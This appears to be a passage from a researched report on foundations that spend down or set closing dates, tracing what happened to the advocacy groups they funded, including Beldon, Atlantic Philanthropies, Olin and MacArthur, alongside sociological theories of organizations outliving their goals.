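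For an advocacy group, a temporary rise in payout may look much like a spend-down. In both cases the group can hire more people now and may have to let them go when the money falls. The main difference is that a group funded by MacArthur can ask for the higher rate to continue, an option that groups funded by Wallace will lose when the fund closes.

### The reasons compared

Funders usually give several reasons. The main ones are urgency, certainty for partners, donor control, the next generation, and political emergency. The table compares four of the decisions.

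| Funder | Closing date | Size | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | December 31, 2045 | $76.9 billion in total assets (2023), plus most of Gates's fortune | Urgency; certainty for partners |
| Dorot Foundation | 2034 | $158 million | Political emergency; urgency |
| Wallace Global Fund | Spending to zero (announced September 2026) | Its entire endowment | Political emergency |
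| Buffett's trust | About ten years after his death | Most of a fortune estimated at $160 billion (2025) | Donor control; doubts about later generations |

A perpetual foundation offers its partners more years of possible support, but Gates's argument was about certainty. The foundation's old closing date depended on when particular people died, and nobody could plan around that. With a calendar date, partners know how long they have. Gates told Beaty that 20 years was the right balance between making as much progress as possible and "giving people a lot of notice" that the money would be gone. Grantees still know only when the last grant could come, because whether they get one depends on the foundation's choices before then.

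Donor control plays a smaller part in Gates's explanation than in Buffett's. Beaty reports that closing sooner makes the foundation more likely to honor Gates's intentions, a milder version of Higgins's argument against perpetual foundations. Donor control was a much clearer motive for the John M. Olin Foundation, which closed in 2005. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that its founder had feared it would stray from its conservative principles if it continued indefinitely. Closing the foundation could prevent that even if it funded groups that expected to promote those principles for generations.

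Gates also hoped that dealing with today's problems would leave future donors free to work on others. His version of the argument from the next generation rests on confidence in later philanthropists, while Buffett's rests on doubt about later trustees. Both can support a closing date, because a donor may trust the rich donors of 2060 to choose good causes with their own money and still not want trustees he never met choosing causes with his.

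### Do funders close so that their grantees will not perpetuate themselves?

No funder discussed here has said it set a closing date to guard against self-perpetuating grantees. The Gates Foundation and Dorot have both explained their decisions publicly, and neither gives this as a reason. Olin worried about his own foundation, and Buffett worried about the people who would control his money. The reasons of the Haas Fund and the Wallace Global Fund are less certain, because they may go beyond those in their headlines.

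Public statements are also imperfect evidence of motive. A foundation might set a closing date because it thinks its grantees have become too attached to the problems they work on, but it would have little to gain by saying so, since that would offend people it still had to work with.

The funders' plans are more informative, and they show that the Gates Foundation and Dorot both want to protect their grantees' survival. In its 2025 press release, the Gates Foundation said that it wanted the institutions that outlast it, including nonprofits, to have "the runway they need to plan for the future." Dorot announced its closure before working out the details so that grantees would have time to prepare. Such help makes sense for a vaccine program that will still have children to vaccinate in 2046. But for a campaign whose case might have weakened by then, it could preserve the stake in continuing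 that a closing date was supposed to remove.

Some funders do worry about self-perpetuation, but in their own foundations. One family in Ostrower's study feared creating a bureaucracy in its own foundation, and the Gates Foundation's cap on operating costs applies to its own payroll. If closing dates restrain the groups that foundations support, that is a side effect of decisions donors made for other reasons.

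Dorot's plans suggest that this side effect may be limited. Since 1990 the foundation has run a fellowship that brings young Jewish professionals to Israel for ten months, and about 400 people have taken part. The fellowship will end with the foundation, because Dorot runs it. The New Israel Fund, which promotes liberal democracy in Israel with some of Dorot's money, has its own board and can keep looking for other donors after 2034.

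## Do advocacy groups outlive the problems they were founded to solve?

Some advocacy groups do outlive the problems they were founded to solve. The March of Dimes, which funded the first successful polio vaccine, still exists seven decades later and now works on the health of mothers and babies. Other groups close when they win, and many run out of money or members well before then. The case for using closing dates to restrain advocacy depends on how often groups outlast their purpose, and on whether they do so because the people inside them want to keep their positions. Sociologists have offered this kind of explanation for more than a century, but it is hard to test.

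### How a means becomes an end

The explanation usually starts with Robert Michels, who belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). His 1911 book about the party appeared in English in 1915 as *Political parties*. He wanted to know why a small group of officials ran a party that believed in democracy.

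The extracts published as *Oligarchy* begin with workers who are weak alone and therefore have to organize. Thousands of members cannot debate every decision, so they appoint delegates. As the work grows more complicated, the delegates need skills that most members lack, and the organization starts to pay them full-time salaries. In the early days of German socialism, a local representative kept his ordinary job, and any pay from the party was small and temporary. The professionals who succeeded him lived on the party's money and became hard to replace. Over time, they began to regard the office as their property.

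The party's training school in Berlin shows what its officials stood to lose. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. He noticed that this last group tended to be discontented with the party afterwards.

Socialists defended the growing power of officials by arguing that organization was their only means of reaching socialism. If organization and internal democracy conflicted, they would give up democracy. Members now had to put protecting the organization, which began as a means, ahead of nearly everything else.

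Robert Michels's conclusion, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, was "Who says organization says oligarchy." This claim concerns who governs an organization, and it does not imply that officials will keep the organization alive after its problem is gone. To do that, they must also want to keep their positions and be able to persuade somebody to pay for them. A single German party is also weak evidence for an iron law, and later researchers found exceptions, such as a labor union that its members did control. Many advocacy groups have no voting members, so their staff answer to a board and to funders instead.

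Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described a related process in bureaucracies, which he called the displacement of goals. An organization needs its staff to behave reliably, so it teaches them to respect its rules. To be safe, it instills more respect than the work requires. Staff then come to value the rules for their own sake and follow them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats the purpose. In one example, officials held that Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole, could not become a US citizen because the American expedition had taken him out of the country, which interrupted his five years of residence.

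Merton's concept is narrower than the modern idea of goal displacement, since the rules replace the goal whether or not the organization's survival is at stake. He also thought it "much too facile and partly erroneous" to blame resistance to change on vested interests alone. Officials take pride in their craft and resist changes that outsiders impose on it. A closing date cannot do much about that pride, so a lobbyist who has spent ten years mastering pesticide law may oppose its repeal even if she knows her employer will dissolve next year.

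The sociologist John Tsouderos found some evidence that organizations keep growing after their support has begun to shrink. He followed membership, income, spending, property and administrative staff in ten voluntary associations. Membership began to fall first and income later, but spending, property and the number of administrators kept rising slowly throughout. Ten associations are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern might reflect slow budgeting as much as self-interest.

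### The polio charity

The best-known case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938 to fight polio and chose Basil O'Connor, his former law partner, to run it. The foundation had 3,100 county chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, for research and patient care.

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the leaders of the March of Dimes prepared for success. When Jonas Salk began work on a polio vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, its president, Basil O'Connor, told a friend, Melvin Glasser, that he felt like the head of General Motors and that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete." He invited Glasser to take charge of worrying about the foundation's future.

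Glasser turned to opinion researchers. In early 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation and which other health problems they thought important. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could probably take on other diseases if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class volunteers.

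Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission. The problem had to threaten people of every class in every region, so that it would suit "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base." He also looked for needs that other national agencies were neglecting and found 16. The leaders rejected aging partly because they thought it would not interest the chapters. They worried that the shame surrounding mental illness would put off donors and that volunteers would have nothing useful to do.

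Salk's vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would add arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work on polio, and would drop the disease from its name.

The public was slow to follow. Donations began falling soon after the vaccine succeeded and fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. In 1964 the foundation gave up its arthritis program to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation and concentrated on birth defects. Donations rose the next year for the first time in a decade. They did not return to their 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s, when inflation had cut the value of a dollar by at least two-thirds. The March of Dimes says it officially took its present name in 1979.

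Turgot expected voluntary gifts to stop when the need stopped. Gifts to the foundation shrank for a decade but never stopped, and it still had $35 million in revenues in 1958. That left it time and money to find another cause that people would pay for, so losing much of its original support led it to change its purpose rather than close.

### Adaptation or self-service?

The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation just as the vaccine was arriving. His book *The Volunteers* (1957), which grew out of the Columbia research, predicted that the foundation would "make a successful adjustment to the achievement of its major goal," because its volunteers had already turned it into more than a single-purpose charity. In *Voluntary Associations*, a later encyclopedia article, Sills wrote that his prediction had been correct, since the foundation was still a successful health charity in 1967.

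Sills correctly predicted that the foundation would survive, though he made the transition sound easier than it was. Donations did not begin to recover until 1965. The foundation had enlisted Columbia to help plan its future, so Sills was not a complete outsider. Survival is a questionable test anyway, because a purely self-serving organization would pass it too.

Sills relied on an idea from Peter Blau, who had studied two government agencies and found that they took up new goals as they achieved old ones. Blau called this the succession of goals and attributed it to an organization's need "to provide incentives for its members and to justify its existence." On this account, a new goal may serve both the public and the organization.

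The polio foundation's choices support both readings. It began planning its survival before it had a vaccine, and it chose a cause partly to suit its fundraising. O'Connor said that closing such an experienced and popular organization would be a "criminal disservice to the American people," but as its president he had an interest in keeping it open. He did give up arthritis once another charity was ready to lead the work, although by then the new causes had failed to excite donors. The foundation also hired Virginia Apgar, who had devised the standard score for a newborn's health, and she taught the public about birth defects, which many families had kept hidden.

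The foundation responded to its success against polio by looking for another disease, so it did not have to pretend that polio was still spreading. This fact matters most to the argument about closing dates, because the harm they are supposed to prevent arises only if a group stays with its old issue and overstates the danger. An advocacy group that wins a restriction and then moves on to a new issue may waste its donors' money, but it does not block repeal of the first restriction.

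Sills also compared four older associations whose circumstances had changed.

| Association | Original goal | What changed | What it did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's Christian Temperance Union | Encourage people not to drink | The middle class became more tolerant of alcohol | Condemned middle-class drinkers | Same size, but "in retreat" |
| Townsend Organization | National pensions for the old, to end the Depression | The Depression ended and private pensions spread | Offered recreation and sold goods to support itself | Sharp fall in membership |
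| Young Men's Christian Association | Improve young men's spiritual, mental and social condition | Society became more secular | Shifted from evangelism to sport and social activities | Broader membership |
| American National Red Cross | Relieve suffering in wars and disasters | The world wars ended and government disaster relief grew | Added public health work and a blood donor program | Grew in size and influence |

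The Townsend Organization is the clearest example of an organization trying to keep itself alive. It sold retail goods partly for that purpose and still failed, so wanting to survive is evidently not enough. The temperance union still existed when Rollins (2005) spent two years observing it, though she described its condition as "persistence without performance." But she thought some groups fail because other organizations have abandoned or adjusted goals that those groups still hold. Members of the temperance union could reasonably say that alcohol continued to do harm and that everyone else had stopped trying to prevent it. Sills warned that four case studies could not show when organizations will adapt.

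### Who pays for advocacy groups

Members who fund a group can stop paying when they think the problem is over. Outside funding weakens that check. The political scientist Jack Walker (1983) found that such funding was more important than most scholars had assumed. He sent questionnaires to 913 interest groups listed in a directory of Washington organizations and received 564 usable replies. He reported a response rate of 64.8%, but 564 is 61.8% of 913, so he may have counted only about 870 groups as eligible.

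Earlier research had concentrated on how leaders attract and keep members. Walker concluded that founding and maintaining groups depended even more on raising money from patrons outside the membership, such as foundations, rich individuals, businesses or government agencies. He also compared the policy goals of groups with those of their patrons, since patrons can influence which views organized groups represent. A second survey followed in 1985, and researchers can still use both through the archive *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States* (2006).

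Surveys of founders support a weaker version of this finding. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* reports that many public interest groups formed at a patron's request, but that most did not and independent founders mattered more. A related survey of 60 founders, *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), names growing patronage as one cause of the increase in such groups, along with low start-up costs, greater affluence and education, and rapid social change. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) emphasizes another of Walker's conclusions, that how a group survives depends on whether it can draw on a natural membership or must find patrons.

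These results are compatible, because the person who starts a group need not be the one who keeps it going. A founder may start a group independently with volunteers and rely on foundation grants ten years later. The effect of a funder's closing date depends more on who sustains the group than on who started it. A funder that closes can end its own support, but an independent founder may also be good at finding another patron.

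Walker drew his sample from a directory of Washington organizations, which lists only groups that still exist. His surveys therefore show how surviving groups fund themselves, but they cannot show how many groups close when they lose their patrons.

### Accumulation and mortality

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies accumulate interest groups. Groups form slowly because people can benefit from a group's work without contributing to it, but once formed they tend to last unless war, revolution or dictatorship destroys them. Olson thought that the build-up of groups seeking advantages for their members slowed economic growth, which helped to explain why postwar Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain. Most of his examples were unions, cartels and professional bodies, whose members gain materially from collective action. A group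 that campaigns for a public cause may find it harder to keep its supporters.

Accumulation does not require that groups live forever. Suppose that B new groups form in a field each year and that a fraction m of existing groups closes. If there are N groups this year, next year there will be

N × (1 − m) + B

The number of groups eventually settles at B / m. Suppose, using invented rates, that 20 groups are founded and 5% of existing groups close each year. A field that starts empty would have about 257 groups after 20 years and would level off at 400, but only about 36% of the groups founded at the start would still exist after 20 years. Olson could therefore be right about the total even if most individual groups are short-lived.

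Political scientists who study the deaths of advocacy groups directly have borrowed from ecology. Virginia Gray and David Lowery treated lobbying organizations in American states somewhat like animals that share a habitat. Each state has a limited supply of potential members, money and political attention, so crowding limits how many organizations it can support. Anthony Nownes and Michael Lipinski applied the same approach to the deaths of national gay and lesbian rights groups. Under this theory, deaths should be common when a type of group is new and few people accept it, become rarer as it gains acceptance, and rise again as groups compete for the same supporters. If the theory is right, a group's survival depends partly on its rivals, and it may die even though the problem it was founded to solve has not improved.

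Research on how often advocacy groups close often uses lists of registered lobbyists. An organization that disappears from a list may have closed, merged or just stopped lobbying, so treating every disappearance as a closure could exaggerate how often groups close.

Large campaigns can also be brief. Kleidman (1994) compared the umbrella organizations of three American peace mobilizations, which ran in 1936–37, 1957–63 and 1979–86. The second, against nuclear testing, ended in 1963, the year a treaty banned most tests. The other two ended before the problems they addressed were solved. The danger of war had not passed in 1937, and both superpowers still had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1986.

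A high closure rate among advocacy groups would weaken the premise that they persist by default, but bias would still be a worry, since insecure funding also gives a group reason to sound alarmed. There is also a selection effect, which can occur even if no group changes its mind to protect its income. Suppose that some groups announce that a danger has passed while others sincerely believe it has not. Donors will stop supporting the first kind, and those groups will close. Ten years later, nearly all the surviving groups will say that the danger remains.

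### Two groups that closed

The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to legalize same-sex marriage throughout the United States. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in Obergefell v. Hodges that every state had to allow it. The group wound down over the following months and closed, as Wolfson had said it would once it won.

Jubilee 2000 began in Britain as a campaign to cancel the unpayable debts of the world's poorest countries by the end of the year 2000. It had the date in its name, and the British coalition closed on schedule. By then creditors had promised substantial relief, but poor countries still owed a great deal. Some campaigners carried on in successor groups, including the Jubilee Debt Campaign.

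Freedom to Marry could close cleanly because everyone could tell when it had won. In a 1947 passage that Sills quotes, the sociologist Reinhard Bendix thought it misleading to suppose that a ruling clique can prevent an organization's success while everyone else agrees on what success means. Leaders can keep their power only "as long as disagreement is widespread" about the goal or how to reach it. After Obergefell, a director who wanted to keep campaigning for a right to marry would have had trouble explaining what the money was for. Jubilee 2000 had a definite date, but its aim was less clear because campaigners and creditors could disagree about which debts a country was unable to pay.

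Both groups also committed early to closing. Donors and staff knew from the start, or well before the end, that the work was temporary, so closing broke no promises. If a board first raises the subject after a victory, its staff will already have planned their careers around staying.

Groups also close more easily when their staff have other work to go to. Other gay rights groups were still fighting discrimination in jobs and housing, and they could use people with experience of winning campaigns. The students from the Berlin party school who returned to manual labor had much more to lose. Mill used the same reasoning when he proposed to keep paying clergy whose duties Parliament had ended. A modern funder could similarly pay for severance and job-search help, which would cost far less than supporting a group indefinitely.

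### When the problem really does last

Many groups persist because their problems do. In 1865, with slavery about to end, William Lloyd Garrison proposed that the American Anti-Slavery Society dissolve. Wendell Phillips and most of the members refused, because freed people still could not vote. The society closed in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment had barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. The later history of Black voting rights in the South suggests that the society closed too soon, though a critic in 1865 might have called its decision to continue self-perpetuation.

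The March of Dimes stopped aiding polio patients before the disease was gone. In a January 1960 column, Eleanor Roosevelt wrote that new cases still occurred and that many earlier patients would need care for a long time, which she expected the March of Dimes to pay for (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960). O'Connor ended the foundation's patient aid that same year. Looking only at whether the organization survived would miss the patients who lost its support.

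How long a group lasts is therefore weak evidence of its motive. Better evidence would come from cases where a problem shrinks sharply, as polio did, by a measure the group does not produce itself. A group that cares mainly about the problem should then describe the danger as smaller, ask for less money or turn to something else. If it keeps making the same claims on weaker evidence, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation.

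Researchers could also compare how serious a group's staff think the problem is with the views of independent experts who know the subject equally well but earn nothing from the campaign. A gap would suggest that working for the group affects judgment, though people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to take a job fighting it. Researchers could account for this by tracking whether people's judgments change after they join or leave.

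Funding changes unrelated to the problem would be even more informative. If a donor closes on a date fixed years earlier and its grantees then begin to describe the danger as more urgent, a change in the danger is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers would need to compare these grantees with similar groups that kept their funding, because news events could alarm both.

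## What happens to advocacy groups when a funder leaves on schedule?

Most advocacy groups carry on after a funder leaves on schedule, usually with less money and fewer staff. Some close, and a few end up larger than before. The Beldon Fund, Atlantic Philanthropies and the John M. Olin Foundation all spent their capital and shut down after years of funding advocacy or the ideas behind it. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations each ended a program but stayed open. All five funders gave some warning, so these cases are a fairly good guide to careful exits. An abrupt exit would probably do more damage.

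### The Beldon Fund

John Hunting created the Beldon Fund in 1982 to support environmental protection. In 1998 he committed it to spending its $100 million endowment within ten years. The endowment came from the sale of his stock in the furniture maker Steelcase. After a slow start, the fund gave between $9.5 million and $15 million a year, three to four times what a perpetual foundation of its size typically gives. It spent about $120 million in all, made its last grants in June 2008 and closed a year later.

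Hunting wanted the groups he funded to outlast his foundation. The Beldon Fund's *Giving While Living* (2009) lists among his reasons for spending out the urgency of environmental problems and the risk that later trustees would ignore his wishes. He also expected a large transfer of wealth between generations to bring new donors into philanthropy. He hoped the organizations Beldon had strengthened would keep winning new laws with other donors' money.

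Grantees knew about the closing date from the start, but some relied on Beldon for more than a quarter of their budgets. When a funder that supplied a share s of a group's income leaves, the group must increase its other income by a fraction s / (1 − s) to stay the same size. That is an increase of a third if the funder supplied a quarter of the group's income, and 100% if it supplied half.

In 2003 Beldon began training its most dependent grantees to raise money, especially from individual donors, instead of making the large exit grants it had considered. It paid for follow-up coaching, asked for plans with dollar targets and had experts assess the plans before it committed more. In its last two years it offered matching grants and gradually reduced its support. By the time it closed, only a few grantees had fully replaced its money, though most had a wider range of donors.

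Five years later, Beldon paid for a second review. For *The Beldon Fund*, Cramer and Kehoe (2014) interviewed 43 people and found that many grantees had cut programs and laid off staff when the money ended. The large grants had contributed to these cuts, because groups had expanded to use them. Beldon also closed during a severe recession, when few foundations were looking for new grantees.

Former Beldon staff helped choose the interviewees, six of whom had worked for the fund or sat on its board. Cramer and Kehoe had also written the fund's previous evaluation. These ties make the report's praise less persuasive than its admissions of failure, which Beldon had less reason to want published.

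The assessment's best figures are for four state affiliates of the League of Conservation Voters Education Fund, a national environmental group. The table shows the budgets, not adjusted for inflation, of their charitable arms, which were the only part Beldon funded.

| State | First year of Beldon funding | Last year (2008) | 2014 | Change after 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $150,000 (2004) | $341,000 | $784,000 | +130% |
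| Minnesota | $67,500 (2002) | $743,000 | $1,100,000 | +48% |
| North Carolina | $208,950 (2003) | $361,800 | $1,617,370 | +347% |
| Wisconsin | $100,000 (2002) | $505,000 | $395,000 | −22% |

Part of North Carolina's increase came from one large, unexpected gift. Wisconsin's charitable budget shrank, but its political arm's budget nearly doubled, so the organization as a whole grew by about 20%. All four groups were much larger in 2014 than when Beldon first supported them.

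These groups were atypical of Beldon's grantees because they were central to its strategy and worked in electoral battleground states that national donors already cared about. Beldon had dropped its fifth state, Florida, and the assessment did not cover the groups there.

Beldon's campaign to regulate toxic chemicals in consumer products had more trouble. As Beldon prepared to leave, several other funders seemed ready to take over, but some then gave less or withdrew. Safer States, a network of state campaigns, relied for a while on a large final grant from Beldon and then had to concentrate on fewer states. Meanwhile, the prospects for regulation were improving. In 2013 members of both parties in Congress proposed a reform of the main federal law on toxic chemicals, and Congress passed one in 2016.

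Gifts to the cause declined even though campaigners believed they were close to winning and the need was as great as ever. Cramer and Kehoe's interviewees blamed the small size of the groups, disagreements among their leaders, and donors growing tired of fights that can take decades. Hunting was partly right about new money, since giving by members of a network of health and environmental funders reportedly tripled after Beldon closed. But as the network grew, chemicals policy stopped being its main focus.

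Beldon's money also helped create a new organization just as the fund was leaving. The fund had supported Barbara Sattler, a nursing professor at the University of Maryland, for five years, and she used that time to plan the Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments. By 2014 the alliance had more than 3,000 nurses but was still struggling for money. It had also added energy policy, climate change and hydraulic fracturing to its agenda. A critic might see a group looking for new reasons to exist, though a nurse who worries about pollution could easily care about all three issues.

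### Atlantic Philanthropies in Ireland

Chuck Feeney put more than $1.1 billion into Irish universities and nonprofits through Atlantic Philanthropies. A small part of this went to advocacy. Harvey counts €30 million in grants to 14 Irish human rights organizations between 2004 and 2014 in *Making a Difference*. RAND's *Evaluating Atlantic Philanthropies' Migration Programme for Ireland* reports $40 million for 18 organizations that worked on migration in the same years. The two totals may overlap.

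Atlantic Philanthropies' board decided in 2002 to make its final grants by 2016, and the foundation made its last Irish grant in 2016, according to its own timeline. This was longer notice than Beldon gave, but the schedule changed. *Harvest Time* (2015), the foundation's chronicle of its final years, describes a decision to end regular programs earlier than planned, which forced the foundation to make additional final grants. Many of these required grantees to find matching money.

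Irish groups lost another large funder at about the same time. The One Foundation, which often invested alongside Atlantic, had planned from the outset to operate only from 2004 to 2013. The Irish Times' *Winding down of philanthropic organisations to create €50m funding void* reported that the two together supplied 86% of the foundation money going to Irish nonprofits. The loss of €50 million a year was about half a percent of the sector's total income, which was €10.4 billion in 2012, but some advocacy groups had relied on the two funders for most of their income.

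In the Irish Times' *Ireland's charity crisis*, published about two years later, Ivan Cooper of the Wheel, an association of Irish charities, estimated that some groups would lose 60% to 70% of their revenue. To stay the same size, those groups would have needed to raise 2.5 to 3.3 times as much from their other sources. Few could raise that much from the public, and the Irish government preferred to fund services.

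Older & Bolder closed in 2013, when its Atlantic money ran out. Eight organizations had formed it in 2007 to campaign jointly for older people, and it had achieved its aim of helping bring about a national strategy on ageing. Mary Sutton, who ran Atlantic's work in Ireland, said the foundation had always expected some of the bodies it set up to be temporary. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the outcome that supporters of closing dates want. But the eight member organizations could still lobby separately, and the group's director, Patricia Conboy, thought its closure left older people without a collective voice.

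Marriage Equality, which campaigned for same-sex marriage, went from three full-time staff to one after its Atlantic grant ended in 2012. Irish voters did not approve same-sex marriage until May 2015. Atlantic's closing date did not depend on how close the group was to its goal.

Doras Luimní, a group in Limerick that helps migrants, shrank but did not close. It had received almost €2 million from Atlantic since 2006 and had to make a final grant of about €140,000 last from 2013 to the end of 2017. Its chief executive, Karen McHugh, went from a full-time job to one paid day a week and did much of the remaining work as a volunteer. The Migrant Rights Centre also laid off staff. Elsewhere, Atlantic was restructuring six groups into two new organizations.

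Atlantic's success may have made the loss worse. Disley, Schweppenstedde and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of The Atlantic Philanthropies Migration Programme*, found that by 2014 its migration grantees, all of which had existed before the program, did less casework and more campaigning. Campaigning was the hardest work to fund once Atlantic left.

Groups didn't always prepare, even with long notice. A report that Atlantic commissioned in 2009 warned that a sudden end to its funding would force rights groups to close or shrink greatly, and urged them to cut costs and learn to raise money. Ian Power, director of the youth website SpunOut.ie, admitted that many boards, probably including his own, still started preparing too late. The head of another spend-out foundation told Cramer and Kehoe, "You can be telling them for five years, and they don't get it," referring to grantees who had refused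 help.

The changes these groups won may last longer than the groups do. Disley and colleagues thought that the changes in Irish law would endure but that later governments could undo changes in policy. For example, Atlantic Philanthropies' *Atlantic Insights* (2020) lists a change in American policy toward Cuba among the foundation's achievements, but the first Trump administration reversed much of that change, starting in 2017.

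Atlantic commissioned both Harvey's report and the RAND evaluation, which cover the program up to 2014. They are useful for learning what the grantees did with the money, but they cannot show how the groups fared later, because some were still spending their final grants.

### The Olin Foundation and the judges

The John M. Olin Foundation, whose founder died in 1982, closed in 2005 after giving away roughly $370 million, much of it to conservative scholars, research institutes and university programs. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that received early Olin money, is still influential, and Harvard Law School still has a John M. Olin Center.

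Olin's best-known cause was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyze legal rules. Henry Manne, a law professor, began teaching a two-week economics course to federal judges in 1976. By the late 1990s nearly half of the federal judiciary had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu tested whether the course changed how judges ruled.

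Judges who sign up for an economics course may already be more conservative than those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Ash, Chen and Naidu instead used the fact that judges attended in different years. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, then subtracted the change over the same period among judges who had not attended. Suppose that attending judges ruled against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 48% afterwards, while the rate for other judges rose from 38% to 41%. The estimated effect would be 8 − 3, or 5 percentage points. (These figures are invented to show the method.)

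The researchers applied this to published opinions from the federal appeals courts and to about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. After the course, judges used more economic language, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. They also imposed longer prison sentences. Courts assign most cases to judges roughly at random, so judges could not have produced these results just by choosing different cases.

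The total effect on the courts depends on how many judges attended and how much each one changed. If half of all judges attended and each became 5 points more likely to rule against an agency, the average across the judiciary would move by 2.5 points. A modest change in individual judges could therefore affect many cases.

Attendance was voluntary, so the cause is somewhat uncertain. A judge who was already becoming more interested in markets might have chosen that moment to attend. The researchers adjusted for characteristics that predicted when judges would go, but they could not observe every change in the judges' views.

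Olin was an important supporter of Manne's center, but Manne also raised money from large corporations and other foundations. The study measures the effect of attending the course regardless of who paid, so we can't tell from it how much of the change resulted from Olin's funding.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of Olin's closing date, since a perpetual foundation could have paid for the same course. It does suggest that a temporary program can have lasting results if it reaches people who will hold power for a long time. Federal judges serve for life, and a judge who took the course at 50 might still be hearing cases 25 years later.

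Advocacy can have effects after its funding ends, which is encouraging for a funder who wants lasting influence but less so for anyone who hopes a closing date will limit advocacy. Manne's judges could keep applying what they had learned without further grants. A restriction on AI would also stay in force after the group that campaigned for it had closed, unless a legislature repealed it or the law had its own end date.

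### Two programs that ended while their funders stayed open

The Hewlett Foundation began its Cyber Initiative in 2014 to build a field of cybersecurity policy experts. The foundation planned to run the initiative for five years, later extended it, and ended it in 2023 after spending about $130 million. Its largest early grants, of $15 million each, went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

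A university can keep a center going after its first funder leaves, because it already has buildings, salaried professors and its own fundraisers. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which began with Hewlett's money, outlasted Hewlett's initiative. New donors also appeared, including Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, who has pledged $100 million to cybersecurity. His main interest is protecting ordinary people and local services from attack, which only partly matches Hewlett's interest in policy research.

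MacArthur's exit from nuclear security was harder on its field. In 2021 the foundation, which had been the largest private funder of nuclear weapons policy work, said it would leave by the end of 2023. It made about $30 million in final grants. An outside evaluation had found that the program was unlikely to reach its main goal, which concerned the materials used to make nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons were still as dangerous when MacArthur left the field. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, between MacArthur's announcement and its departure, and repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, set up a nuclear policy fund, but it was much smaller than MacArthur's program. Specialized groups had fewer alternatives than large research institutes, which could move staff to other subjects.

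MacArthur left because it doubted that its strategy would work, but it still had money to give. Beldon and Atlantic did not. A grantee of a closed foundation knows that no argument will bring the money back, while a nuclear policy group could reasonably hope that a new crisis would persuade MacArthur to resume funding. Ending a program may therefore give grantees more reason to stress the danger than closing a foundation does, though no evaluation appears to have tested this.

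### What became of the grantees

The table sorts the clearest cases by outcome. Some groups could appear more than once, since a group can lose staff at first and find new donors later.

| Outcome | Grantees | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Older & Bolder | Closed in 2013 after winning a national strategy on ageing |
| Merger | Six Irish groups funded by Atlantic | Atlantic restructured their work into two new organizations |
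| Shrinkage | Marriage Equality; Doras Luimní; many Beldon grantees | Cut staff, paid hours or programs |
| Replacement by other funders | Conservation leagues in Michigan, Minnesota and North Carolina | Larger budgets six years after Beldon's last grants |
| Survival on an exit grant, at least for a time | Safer States; Irish Council for Civil Liberties | Final grants postponed the loss of income |

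Mergers are less common than a funder might hope. Beldon encouraged some groups with similar missions to merge, but none did, and the attempt damaged relations between them. Atlantic had more success in Ireland, perhaps because it had created some of the bodies it supported. *Sustainable Models of Practice and Legacy Effects* (Murtagh and Grounds, 2016), a study of Atlantic's grantees in Northern Ireland, also covers sharing premises and transferring services to government. Transferring services is of little use to a group whose main work is criticizing the government.

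The groups that did best after Beldon closed were mostly those that attracted new foundations as it was leaving. This fits Walker's finding that advocacy groups depend heavily on outside patrons. It also means that a funder's closing date least affects the groups that are best at finding another funder, and those groups may not have the strongest case.

Nobody can calculate a reliable closure rate from these examples. Newspapers are more likely to report a group's closure than its survival, while a funder's evaluators can more easily interview groups that still exist. None of the reports on the grantees used a comparison group like the one in the study of judges. Irish charities were also losing government grants and public donations during these years, so some of Atlantic's grantees would have had to cut staff even if Atlantic had stayed.

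The evaluations cover budgets, networks, skills and policy victories. They contain little about whether groups changed what they said about the danger, for example whether Safer States described chemicals as more harmful when its money ran short.

### How an exit grant can make a group permanent

The effects of an exit grant can vary widely with how the recipient may use it. In 2013 Atlantic Philanthropies awarded the Irish Council for Civil Liberties €2.825 million over 48 months. Atlantic's *Core, Programmatic and Capital Support for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties* gives the aim as "sustainable and independent capacity" to influence law and policy. Atlantic's last grant in Ireland was another €500,000 to the council, which Atlantic described as core support to help secure the council's long-term sustainability.

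Spread evenly over four years, the 2013 grant was worth about €706,000 a year. Nothing in Atlantic's description suggests it was an endowment. If the council had instead been free to invest the whole sum and had earned 5% a year after inflation, it could have spent about €141,000 a year indefinitely.

At a 5% real return, an endowment must be 20 times the size of a yearly grant to replace it permanently. A group that receives $100,000 a year would need $2 million, which is one reason closing foundations cannot endow every group they support.

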